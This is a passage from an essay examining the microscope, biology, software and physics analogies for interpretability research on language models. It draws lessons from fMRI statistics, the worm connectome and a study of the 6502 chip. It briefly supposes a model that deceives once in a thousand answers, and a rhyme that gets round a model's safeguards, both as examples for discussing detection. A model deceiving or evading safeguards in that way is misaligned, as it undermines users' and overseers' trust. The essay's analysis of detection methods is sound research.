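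Supporters of other comparisons also start from the premise that language models are grown, not built. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay in favour of physics, opens by likening them to a sourdough starter or a bonsai. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the premise directly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, then compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist trying to explain the weather.

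### Description before theory

Another argument is that interpretability is a young field. People had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells, and decades passed in between. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, think interpretability is still at the earlier stage, where even the idea of a feature is "up for debate". They argue that measuring too early can be worse than not measuring, because a precise number may have little to do with the property it is meant to track. In their own work, summary statistics made one change to their feature-finding method look promising, and they realized the statistics were misleading only when they read through the features.

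Olah and Jermyn propose telling real findings from flukes without statistics by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or a fault of the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells. A flawed lens can produce a flare or a blur, but not rows of small compartments. The drawing would be good evidence even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and never mentioned them.

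This seems right about Hooke, but it is harder to apply to features. Olah and Jermyn's own rule requires researchers to rule out every other source of the structure. They warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that affected a network's answer, can look beautifully structured when most of the structure comes from the photograph. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge also has structure before a model processes it, so some of a tidy-looking feature's structure may come from the text or the analysis method. Researchers can find out how much by running the method on an untrained network.

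Lindsey and colleagues similarly defend their case studies by arguing that a microscope's value ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and that their method should be judged by the same standard. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That would be a respectable rate for a microscope, since one good slide can establish that cells exist. They call their published examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

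This criterion is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a discovery. Users of early microscopes had other ways to check what they saw, while for language models the main check is to intervene in the original model. Surprise is a poorer guide than intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether their case studies had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, and their "subjective answer is yes", but they had neither registered their guesses in advance nor run a blinded comparison.

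They also value the microscope as a way to study a model without starting from a hypothesis. Olah gives the example of an image network that recognises dog heads. Suppose a researcher guesses that a certain layer contains a dog-head detector and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find one in that layer's activations. The probe may succeed even if the layer has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would then wrongly take the guess as confirmed. Examining the layer before forming a hypothesis avoids this mistake, but all current tools have assumptions built in. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is trained to describe activations as a sum of a few directions, and it does so whether or not the model works that way.

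### Cells and features

The most specific claim in the biological comparison is that features are the basic units of a model's computation, as cells are of living things. In their footnote to this claim, Lindsey and colleagues say that features are fuzzier than cells and that the notion of a feature "is evolving with improvements to our tools". The dependence on tools is the more serious admission. When researchers trained a longer list of features, the San Francisco feature more or less split into eleven, whereas better lenses showed biologists more detail inside a skin cell without turning it into more than one cell.

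Besides sorting properties into positive, negative and neutral analogies, Hesse asked how they are connected within the source. A property shared by the source and the target supports the conclusion that they share another only if the two properties are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates her scheme with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that the other planets may have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. The similarities are real, but the planets' rotation is weak support for his conclusion because turning on an axis does little to produce inhabitants.

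The cell comparison has the same weakness. Everything in the positive analogy, from small size to discovery with a new tool, is equally true of mitochondria, which are parts of cells. Biologists regard the cell as a basic unit because it has a boundary, keeps itself going, and comes from the division of an earlier cell. These properties belong to the negative analogy, since features have none of them. Whether features are basic units remains open, but their resemblance to cells gives almost no reason to think they are, so the evidence will have to come from networks.

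Features are also supposed to represent something, whereas a liver cell has a function but represents nothing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in the model's activations and for the thing in the world that it stands for, such as a bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A researcher who has found the vehicle still has to show what its content is, and cell biology offers no guidance on how to do that.

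In a 2021 note that he labelled rough, Olah advised readers to take these analogies "with a big grain of salt". He likened features to tiny veins, to genes competing within a genome and to species competing for a place in an ecosystem. He had already seen features split in larger vision models and felt that this was somehow biological, so he tried comparing it to a family tree of species, a bigger ecosystem with more niches and a duplicated genome, but none of these fit well. Having several partly fitting comparisons is useful to a researcher looking for ideas, but a public explainer usually gives readers only one and doesn't mention that its inventors tried others.

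An analogy can also shape research across a whole field. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. Worse still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy can become entrenched because researchers produce data that conform to it. Interpretability runs some risk of this, since a method that can only output features cannot show that a model has none.

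### Full access and no natural parts

Hooke needed a microscope to see cells, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that interpretability researchers can already observe a network with exact precision, reproduce any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body and the shape of every relevant molecule. Even with this access, researchers still do not understand the networks. Other scientists usually start with something they can observe and look for the mathematics behind it, but interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means.

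Researchers can already see a model's numbers, but they lack an agreed way to divide them into parts, and magnification can't supply one. This is probably the most important disanalogy in the public microscope metaphor, which suggests that the obstacle is smallness or darkness and that a stronger lens will remove it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think features are more like subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see, than like things seen through a lens.

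Olah came to accept the comparison with neuroscience after some years of scepticism, because his team kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains, such as a neuron that responds to the same subject across different kinds of image. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he also listed ways his job was easier than a neuroscientist's, beginning with the ability to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he liked. He concluded that researchers should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". People who take the biological comparison too seriously might miss that advice. Biologists often have to settle for small samples and indirect measurements, but a researcher who can rerun a model on a million prompts has less reason to rely on a handful.

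### Reverse engineering a program

Lindsey and colleagues first describe their goal in software terms, as an effort to "reverse engineer" models, before they turn to biology. In this field, the software comparison is older than the comparison to a microscope for language models, and it fits the situation more closely in several ways.

A programmer might write an instruction such as "total = price + 5". A compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer can run but which has lost the names. What remains is something like "take the number at location 4012, add 5, store the result at location 4016". A reverse engineer who has only the machine code can read every instruction and inspect the memory at any moment. The hard part is to work out that location 4012 holds a price. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched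 the two tasks part by part:

| Compiled software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program in machine code | Weights |
| Processor that runs the program | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable, such as a price | Neuron or feature direction |

Comparing a model to a computer program explains why researchers care so much about features. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so researchers can't interpret it until they know what the two activations represent. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is like a memory location that holds part of a price and part of a date.

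The comparison with reverse engineering also offers a reason for optimism. Nobody can understand a model by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts of just twenty tokens. Reverse engineers have the same problem with programs, and they get round it by studying the code, which is a finite description of what a program does on all inputs. A model's weights are a finite description too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field's ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program. This is a far higher bar than the microscope comparison sets, because nobody expects a microscope to give a complete account of an animal, while a program with half its code missing may not run.

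The weak point of the comparison with compiled software is that a person wrote the software, so the reverse engineer knows that its variables once made sense to someone. Nobody chose any variables for Claude, and there may be no tidy set to recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this worry with an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. If it is false, they say, the whole project is intractable.

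Research on arithmetic offers some support for comparing language models to programs and some for comparing them to biology. Researchers found that some small networks add numbers by placing them around a circle, like hours on a clock face, which is an algorithm a person can write down. In larger language models, Lindsey and colleagues report, Nikankin and others instead found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each nudge the answer and are accurate only in combination. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found a version of the clock algorithm in large models as well. Someone who expects a program will look for the clock and may dismiss the heuristics as clutter, while a biologist would be less surprised to find both, since evolution leaves many overlapping and partly redundant mechanisms in place.

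### Looking for laws instead of parts

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody tracks them one by one. For an ideal gas, physicists need only a short equation:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount *n* and temperature *T* of a gas, with *R* a constant. *Interpretability through two lenses* proposes that researchers look for a few similarly general principles in language models instead of compiling an ever-longer catalogue of parts.

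The essay argues that the biological approach adds complexity to something already too complex. Researchers train additional networks to explain one network, and these produce millions of features that someone has to label and that can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. As evidence that simpler patterns exist, the essay cites findings that networks with different designs follow similar paths during training, and that simple linear transformations can line up the internal representations of different models. It acknowledges that features and circuits have already helped researchers steer models and locate faults, and that a physics of models may not produce anything as directly practical.

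A commenter on the essay objected that safety work usually has to deal with local events. If a one-sentence rhyme can get round a model's safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not show the event that people need to prevent. This seems correct. For example, a model that gives dangerous answers to 10 requests in a million has changed its average behaviour by only 0.001%. The commenter also wanted a variable to be one that engineers can adjust easily and predictably, which would count against most candidates for a "temperature" of a language model. The essay's author replied that the laws of thermodynamics are also valuable as general guidance, because they rule out perpetual motion even though they do not tell an engineer how to build an engine.

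The same commenter thought, with good reason, that the contrast between biology and physics was exaggerated. Physicists study abrupt changes such as boiling as well as smooth regularities, and some biologists look for general principles. *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* quotes the biologist Uri Alon, who found that evolution "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". Interpretability researchers have borrowed some of these elements, called motifs. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, features for Dallas raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas, an arrangement Alon had described in living cells. The borrowing has limits, because many standard methods for finding motifs assume that most parts are not connected to one another, which is false of neural networks.

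Studying a system's parts and studying its large-scale laws can also support each other. Olah points out that the gas law fails when a gas condenses into a liquid, and that predicting when this happens requires a theory of molecules. The comparable laws in AI are scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. One of the first papers on them showed an unexplained bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Olah thinks the likely cause is the induction head, a small circuit that spots a repeated sequence and continues it. Models can form induction heads only if they have more than one layer. If he is right, researchers needed the curve to notice the bump and the study of circuits to explain it.

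### What counts as a mechanism

"Mechanism" is a better word than "biology" for what most of these researchers are trying to find, and philosophers have defined it in some detail. Williams and colleagues define a mechanism, in the standard way, as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses a similar definition from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs its function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Neither definition mentions life, so both apply to a heart, a lock or a market.

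The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets only part of this definition. It is an entity, and steering shows one of its effects, but the experiment doesn't show the organisation that connects it to the rest of the model. The graph for the invented National Digital Analytics Group comes closer. It has entities (features for words and letters), an activity (raising one another's strength) and an organisation (three paths that meet at "DAG"). It still omits how attention selected the right words, so philosophers would call it a mechanism sketch. A complete account would also let researchers predict what happens when they change a part, which is why interventions matter so much in this field.

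Getting the right output is not enough. Two pupils can both find that 25 × 12 is 300, one by adding 250 and 50 and the other by multiplying 100 by 3. An explanation that predicts only the answer cannot tell the pupils apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and ask for explanatory faithfulness as well. An explanation has it to the extent that

$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{at every layer } i,$$

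where **s**ᵢ is the list of activations that the explanation predicts and **x**ᵢ is the list that the model really computes, over a whole range of inputs. The range matters. On a single prompt, researchers make a replacement model match the original by adding error nodes, so agreement there proves little. Lindsey and colleagues admit that a chain of influences in one of their graphs "may not even exist within the underlying model", a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness.

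Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct way to divide a model into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one correct underlying explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a "One True Decomposition". They argue that biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, but none of these is the real level at which life works. They think researchers should likewise choose the division of a model that best serves their purpose, such as controlling its output or detecting deception.

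The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model's activations are a matter of fact, while the grouping of them into features is partly a choice. A short list of features and a long one could both reproduce the activations fairly well. On Williams and colleagues' view, it is therefore not a problem that a feature splits when the list gets longer. But this view makes the map metaphor harder to defend, because if the number of features depends on the researcher's purpose, "a small fraction of the concepts in the model" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to count them.

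## What microscopes, brain scans and wiring diagrams showed in their own fields

Microscopes and brain scanners are best known for their successes, but scientists have also used both to make real observations that they misunderstood for a long time, and observations that seemed convincing but turned out to be false.

### From cork to cell theory

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke described a thin slice of cork that looked, under his microscope, to be full of small compartments, which he called cells. He counted about sixty in an eighteenth of an inch, which makes 1,080 to the inch and about 1.26 billion to the cubic inch. The figure was reasonable, but Hooke was looking at the empty walls of dead cells, and he thought the compartments were probably channels for the plant's juices.

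Schwann published his cell theory 174 years after Hooke's *Micrographia*, and biologists didn't replace his mistaken account of how cells form until the 1850s. Better lenses account for only part of the progress over that time. Botanists and zoologists also had to find cells in many kinds of tissue, notice that most contain a nucleus, and watch them divide.

Early lenses bent different colours by different amounts and did not bring all the light to one focus, so small objects could appear with fringes and rings around them. In 1823 the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that animal tissues of every kind consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across, which seemed to be a single basic unit for muscle, nerve and skin. Four years later Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister examined such tissues with a microscope that Lister had designed to correct these faults, and they could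 not find the globules.

Better instruments brought new artefacts. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron microscopists saw folded pouches inside bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed several functions for them. In the 1970s, researchers who froze bacteria quickly instead of preserving them with chemicals found few or none, because the chemicals had produced the pouches.

Mesosomes count against Olah and Jermyn's proposal that researchers can recognise a real finding by structure too intricate to be a fault of the instrument. These pouches were intricate, and many laboratories saw them. Biologists ruled them out, as they had the globules, by looking again with a method that had different faults. A reader who hears of an "AI microscope" can fairly conclude that researchers have seen something, but should still ask whether a second method shows the same thing and whether anyone knows what that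 thing does. Logothetis and Wandell (2004) similarly say that every tool in neuroscience, "including the microscope", gives information about only some parts of what neurons compute.

### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner is a powerful magnet with a radio transmitter and receiver. Hydrogen nuclei in the body's water behave like tiny magnets, and slightly more of them line up with the scanner's field than against it. A radio pulse tips them out of line, and as they return they give off a faint signal that depends on their surroundings.

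In structural MRI, software can turn these signals into a picture of anatomy because water in healthy brain tissue gives a different signal from water in a tumour or a swelling. For diagnosis, doctors mostly use this kind of scan. They have spent decades comparing the pictures with what surgeons and pathologists found in the same patients, so they know fairly well what an unusual bright patch is likely to mean.

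Functional MRI (fMRI) uses the same machine to estimate which parts of the brain are working harder during a task. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and usually bring in more oxygen than the neurons use, as Turner (2016) explains in *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*. Blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up, so the scanner can detect the change. The signal peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. By then the person has often finished the task, as the philosopher Adina Roskies notes in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007).

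The measurement is coarse as well as late. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each of which can contain a million or so cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. Roskies adds that researchers cannot tell from the signal whether active neurons are exciting or inhibiting others, or whether a few neurons changed a lot or many changed a little. Even the signal's link to the brain's energy use is less dependable than researchers had assumed. In work announced by the Technical University of Munich (TUM 2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues found that the signal moved in the opposite direction to oxygen use in about 40% of the voxels where it changed significantly.

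Researchers use statistics to turn the signal into a coloured image. In a typical experiment, the person alternates between a task and rest, or between two tasks that differ in one respect. For each voxel, software subtracts one condition from the other and tests whether the difference is larger than noise would probably produce. It colours the voxels that pass and lays them over a grey structural scan. A region that "lights up" is therefore one where the difference in blood oxygen passed a threshold, though the rest of the brain was active too. Klein, in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging*, concludes that such pictures are poor evidence of what a region does, and that researchers should use them to decide where to analyse the data further.

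"MRI for AI" blurs the difference between structural MRI and functional MRI (fMRI). Amodei's comparison is with a doctor diagnosing a disease. Doctors mostly use structural MRI for this, and much of the public's trust in MRI comes from that use. Labelling a model's active features with concepts is closer to fMRI, in which scientists infer something about a person's thoughts from brain activity. *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain* (Bownds, 2008) quotes the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, who wrote that fMRI "is not and will never be a mind reader" but also rejected the view that it is worthless. The metaphor understates one advantage of interpretability research, which is that researchers can read a model's activations directly, whereas fMRI measures neural activity indirectly through blood flow.

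### A dead salmon and 8,064 tests

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, about a brain scan of a dead salmon. The fish was about 18 inches long and weighed 3.8 pounds. The researchers bought it at a fish market and scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. During the scan, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Blocks of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest, and the scanner recorded 140 images of the whole brain in just under six minutes.

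Bennett and colleagues then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, one voxel at a time. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the fish's brain cavity.

One chance in 1,000 sounds strict, but the researchers ran 8,064 tests. The number of voxels they should expect to pass by luck is

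$$8{,}064 \times 0.001 \approx 8,$$

and if the tests were independent, the probability that at least one passes would be

$$1 - 0.999^{8064} \approx 0.9997.$$

The salmon scan had 16 false positives, twice the eight expected by chance. That isn't surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software blurs them together before testing, so false positives come in clumps, which look more convincing than scattered dots. In a typical scan of 130,000 voxels, the same threshold would produce about 130 false positives.

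The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections that suit brain data better. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the 5% limit to 25%.

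Bennett and colleagues were criticizing uncorrected statistics, not fMRI itself. In the journal article they later published under the same title, they counted how many fMRI studies from 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. The count was 193 out of 260 in *NeuroImage* and 42 out of 68 in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, but only 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session. The software for making the correction was already standard, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided it because they didn't want to lose their results.

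Interpretability research offers many more chances for a false positive. Suppose someone searches 30 million features for ones that are more active when a model gives false answers, using a few dozen prompts and the salmon study's threshold. As many as 30,000 could pass by chance. The researcher can correct for the number of tests or check the best candidates on new prompts, and readers of a developer's explainer should want to know whether anyone did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects tests that apply the salmon study's approach to AI methods.

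### Reading thoughts from active regions

In November 2007 *The New York Times* printed an article by researchers who had scanned voters' brains while showing them pictures of presidential candidates. Poldrack, a neuroscientist who uses fMRI himself, quotes some of the article's claims in the slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. One was that pictures of Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". Another was that activity in the insula showed that voters who disliked John Edwards felt disgust when they saw him. Poldrack complained that the researchers had put people in a scanner and told "a story about it" (quoted in Burock, 2009).

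This error is called reverse inference. Showing people frightened faces reliably activates the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, so a scientist can predict activity there from the task. But the scientist can't conclude from an active amygdala that a person is frightened, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains.

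A year before the election article, Poldrack had worked out how weak such an inference can be. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), he examined one of the best-known links in neuroscience, between language and Broca's area, by searching a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in that area.

| Type of comparison | Area active | Area not active | Share active |
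|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

More than half of the comparisons in which Broca's area was active did not involve language. Activity was about 2.3 times as likely in a language task as in another task (19.1 / 8.5). A scientist who sees the activity should multiply the odds that the person is using language by this ratio, called the Bayes factor. Even odds would rise to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 69%. Statisticians conventionally treat a factor below 3 as weak evidence. Broca's area is in the inferior frontal cortex, the "empathy" region in the election article.

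The strength of a reverse inference depends on how selective the region is, so researchers who concluded that it is always invalid went too far. Poldrack found that a smaller region gave better evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one ten times as wide. According to the abstract of UC Irvine's talk *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), Roskies has since argued that critics are too harsh on reverse inference and that forward inference, from task to region, has more problems than people recognise.

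Saying "Claude is thinking about bridges" because a feature is active is a reverse inference, though it can be a good one. Templeton and colleagues showed that at least the strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are selective. Rarer and more alarming concepts need more selective features. If a model deceived once in 1,000 answers, a feature might be active on 90% of its deceptive answers and 1% of its honest ones. Over a million answers, the feature would be active on 900 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the answers that activated it would be deceptive.

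### Seventy teams and one dataset

What a brain scan appears to show depends a lot on who analyses it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same fMRI data from 108 people deciding whether to take financial risks. Each team had up to 100 days to answer nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular aspect of the task. The teams used their usual methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way.

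For one of the nine hypotheses, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result, and for each of three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also let researchers bet on the results, and the bettors, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected far more positive findings than the teams reported.

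The teams disagreed less before they applied thresholds. At that stage each team had a map with a number for every voxel, and for each hypothesis a large group of teams had very similar maps. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on how to display brain images, objects that people cite the study almost entirely for the disagreement. The objection seems fair, since the teams had measured much the same thing and then disagreed about where to set the threshold.

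Circuit diagrams of language models also depend on researchers' choices about how to prune the graph and group the features. Two careful teams could start from the same graph and publish different diagrams, so a diagram's details deserve less trust than the main paths through the graph. Publishing the unpruned graph would help, just as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that laboratories share their unthresholded maps.

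### Why a brain image is not a photograph

Roskies assumes, plausibly in her view but without testing it, that the public reads brain images as photographs of the brain at work. She argues about what would follow from this, comparing brain images with photographs on three grounds for trusting photographs.

In scans of brain activity, software assigns colours to represent the results of a calculation about magnetism in water. Brain activity has no colour or brightness that an image could reproduce in the way a photograph reproduces the red of a car.

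People also understand how photographs depend on their subjects. They know that a photograph of a car would look different if the car were another color, and they know roughly what could fool a camera, such as a wax figure in place of a person. Brain images depend on brain activity too, which is why Roskies calls fMRI an invaluable tool. But few people outside the field know what else could have produced the same image, and even specialists know only some of the possibilities.

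Her third ground is the most useful for thinking about AI. People can interpret most photographs from what is in the picture, but a brain image lacks the information needed to interpret it. Roskies calls such images "belief-opaque". A brain image doesn't show what the comparison task was, even though that choice changes the result. Subtracting a scan of someone at rest from a scan of them reading gives a different image from subtracting a scan of them looking at meaningless letters. The image also doesn't show which statistical test was used, or whether it comes from one brain or an average of twenty. Roskies compares an averaged image to a multiple exposure that nobody can recognise as such.

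The small circuit diagrams in developer explainers also don't show the choices researchers made in producing them. A box labeled "Texas" with an arrow to "Austin" doesn't show how many features the researchers put in the box, how much they pruned, or that the arrow belongs to the replacement model rather than the original language model. These choices may all be sound, but readers can't check them by looking more closely at the picture, as they could with a photograph.

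### The wiring diagram of a worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has the strongest claim to a completely mapped nervous system. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of its 302 neurons in a paper with the page heading "The mind of a worm". They had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices in an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one slice to the next.

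Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring diagram to work out how the worm backs away from a touch on the head. They followed the connections from the touch-sensitive cells to the ones that drive movement, and used them to choose which neurons to kill with a laser. By observing which worms no longer responded, they learned which connections mattered.

Nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram alone. The diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly, and it leaves out chemical signals that travel between neurons that are not directly connected. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy.

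A language model's developers have its weights from the start, and these include the strength and sign of every connection. The worm's diagram lacks that information. So when an explainer presents a model's "wiring diagram" as a discovery, the term must refer to something else, usually an attribution graph. This graph is closer to a record of how the model processed one prompt than to a map of all its connections.

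### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists have difficulty judging whether their methods lead to understanding because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on something people do understand, the MOS 6502 chip and a nearly identical chip used in early Atari consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a light microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors connect. Their diagram was accurate enough for a simulated chip to start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The complete diagram was enough to simulate the chip because engineers already knew how a single transistor behaves.

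Jonas and Kording then treated the chip like a laboratory animal and the three games as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. No transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake some of the 385 for *Donkey Kong* transistors.

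Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A more elaborate analysis of all the transistors together picked out real signals, including the clock that keeps the chip in step. None of the methods came close to showing that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses it to move or combine numbers held in small stores, which is what an engineering student learns.

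Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a chip. Starting a video game also involves many operations at once, and they thought they might have learned more by disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single sum. Interpretability researchers can study similarly simple tasks. They can ask a model only for the opposite of "small", vary one word, and turn a feature up or down instead of just removing it. Their experiments should therefore be more informative than the ones on the chip, but the *Donkey Kong* mistake is still easy to make. If suppressing a feature stops a model from rhyming, the feature may be specific to rhyme, or it may do something more general that rhyming depends on.

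Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how neuroscientists have dealt with this problem in animals. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down immediately, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song eventually recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed other regions that the song depends on, so the first experiment alone made the silenced region look more essential than it was. Removing part of a language model can cause the opposite error, making the part look less essential than it is, because later parts sometimes compensate within the same computation.

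A study of mice shows how comparing interventions can answer a question that a single intervention cannot. Before a mouse makes a learned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern there quickly returned. When they silenced both sides, it did not return before the mouse had to move. From these two results, they worked out that each side can maintain the plan for the movement alone and restore it in the other.

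## Measurements of how much of a model has been mapped

White and his colleagues could call the worm's wiring diagram complete because everyone agrees on what to count, and the worm has 302 neurons. Anthropic's researchers have never had such a total for a Claude model. The percentages they have published are shares of different things, such as the variation in one layer's activations, the boroughs of London or the prompts the researchers tried.

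### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2024 work that Anthropic presented as a map of Claude's mind covered a single point in the model, the residual stream halfway through the layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers and California all contributed to the answer, Sacramento. But on some other prompts they found only features related to the input or the output, and they suspected that the steps in between took place in layers they had not examined.

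The three autoencoders each explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the 65% figure overstates how closely the reconstructions match the activations. If an activation typically differs from its mean by 10 units, its variance is about 100. A reconstruction that explains 65% of that variance leaves 35 unexplained, so it typically misses by √35, or about 6 units.

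The length of the longest list of features is also misleading because it includes dead features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the list | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a concept that comes up once in 50 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample. Still, a list eight times as long had only about four times as many live features.

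"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet clearly knew had features. The researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would just be enough. When asked, the model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary of features had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

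The borough figure is probably the most informative measure of coverage for Claude 3 Sonnet, because anyone can look up the total number of boroughs and the researchers had separate evidence that the model contained information about the missing ones. But it covers only boroughs, and a missing feature doesn't prove that the autoencoder has lost the information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even without a feature for the city itself.

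Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A list with 12 million live features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. Researchers should expect to need about a billion live features for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

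The same relationship helps explain why finding a complete set of features would take so much computation. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times, ten times as many features need ten times as much text, and so a hundred times the computation. The largest run had about 12 million live features. A billion would be about 83 times as many, so on these assumptions they would take about 7,000 (83²) times the computation of that run, for one layer. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in all the layers with their method would take much more computation than training the model had, and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

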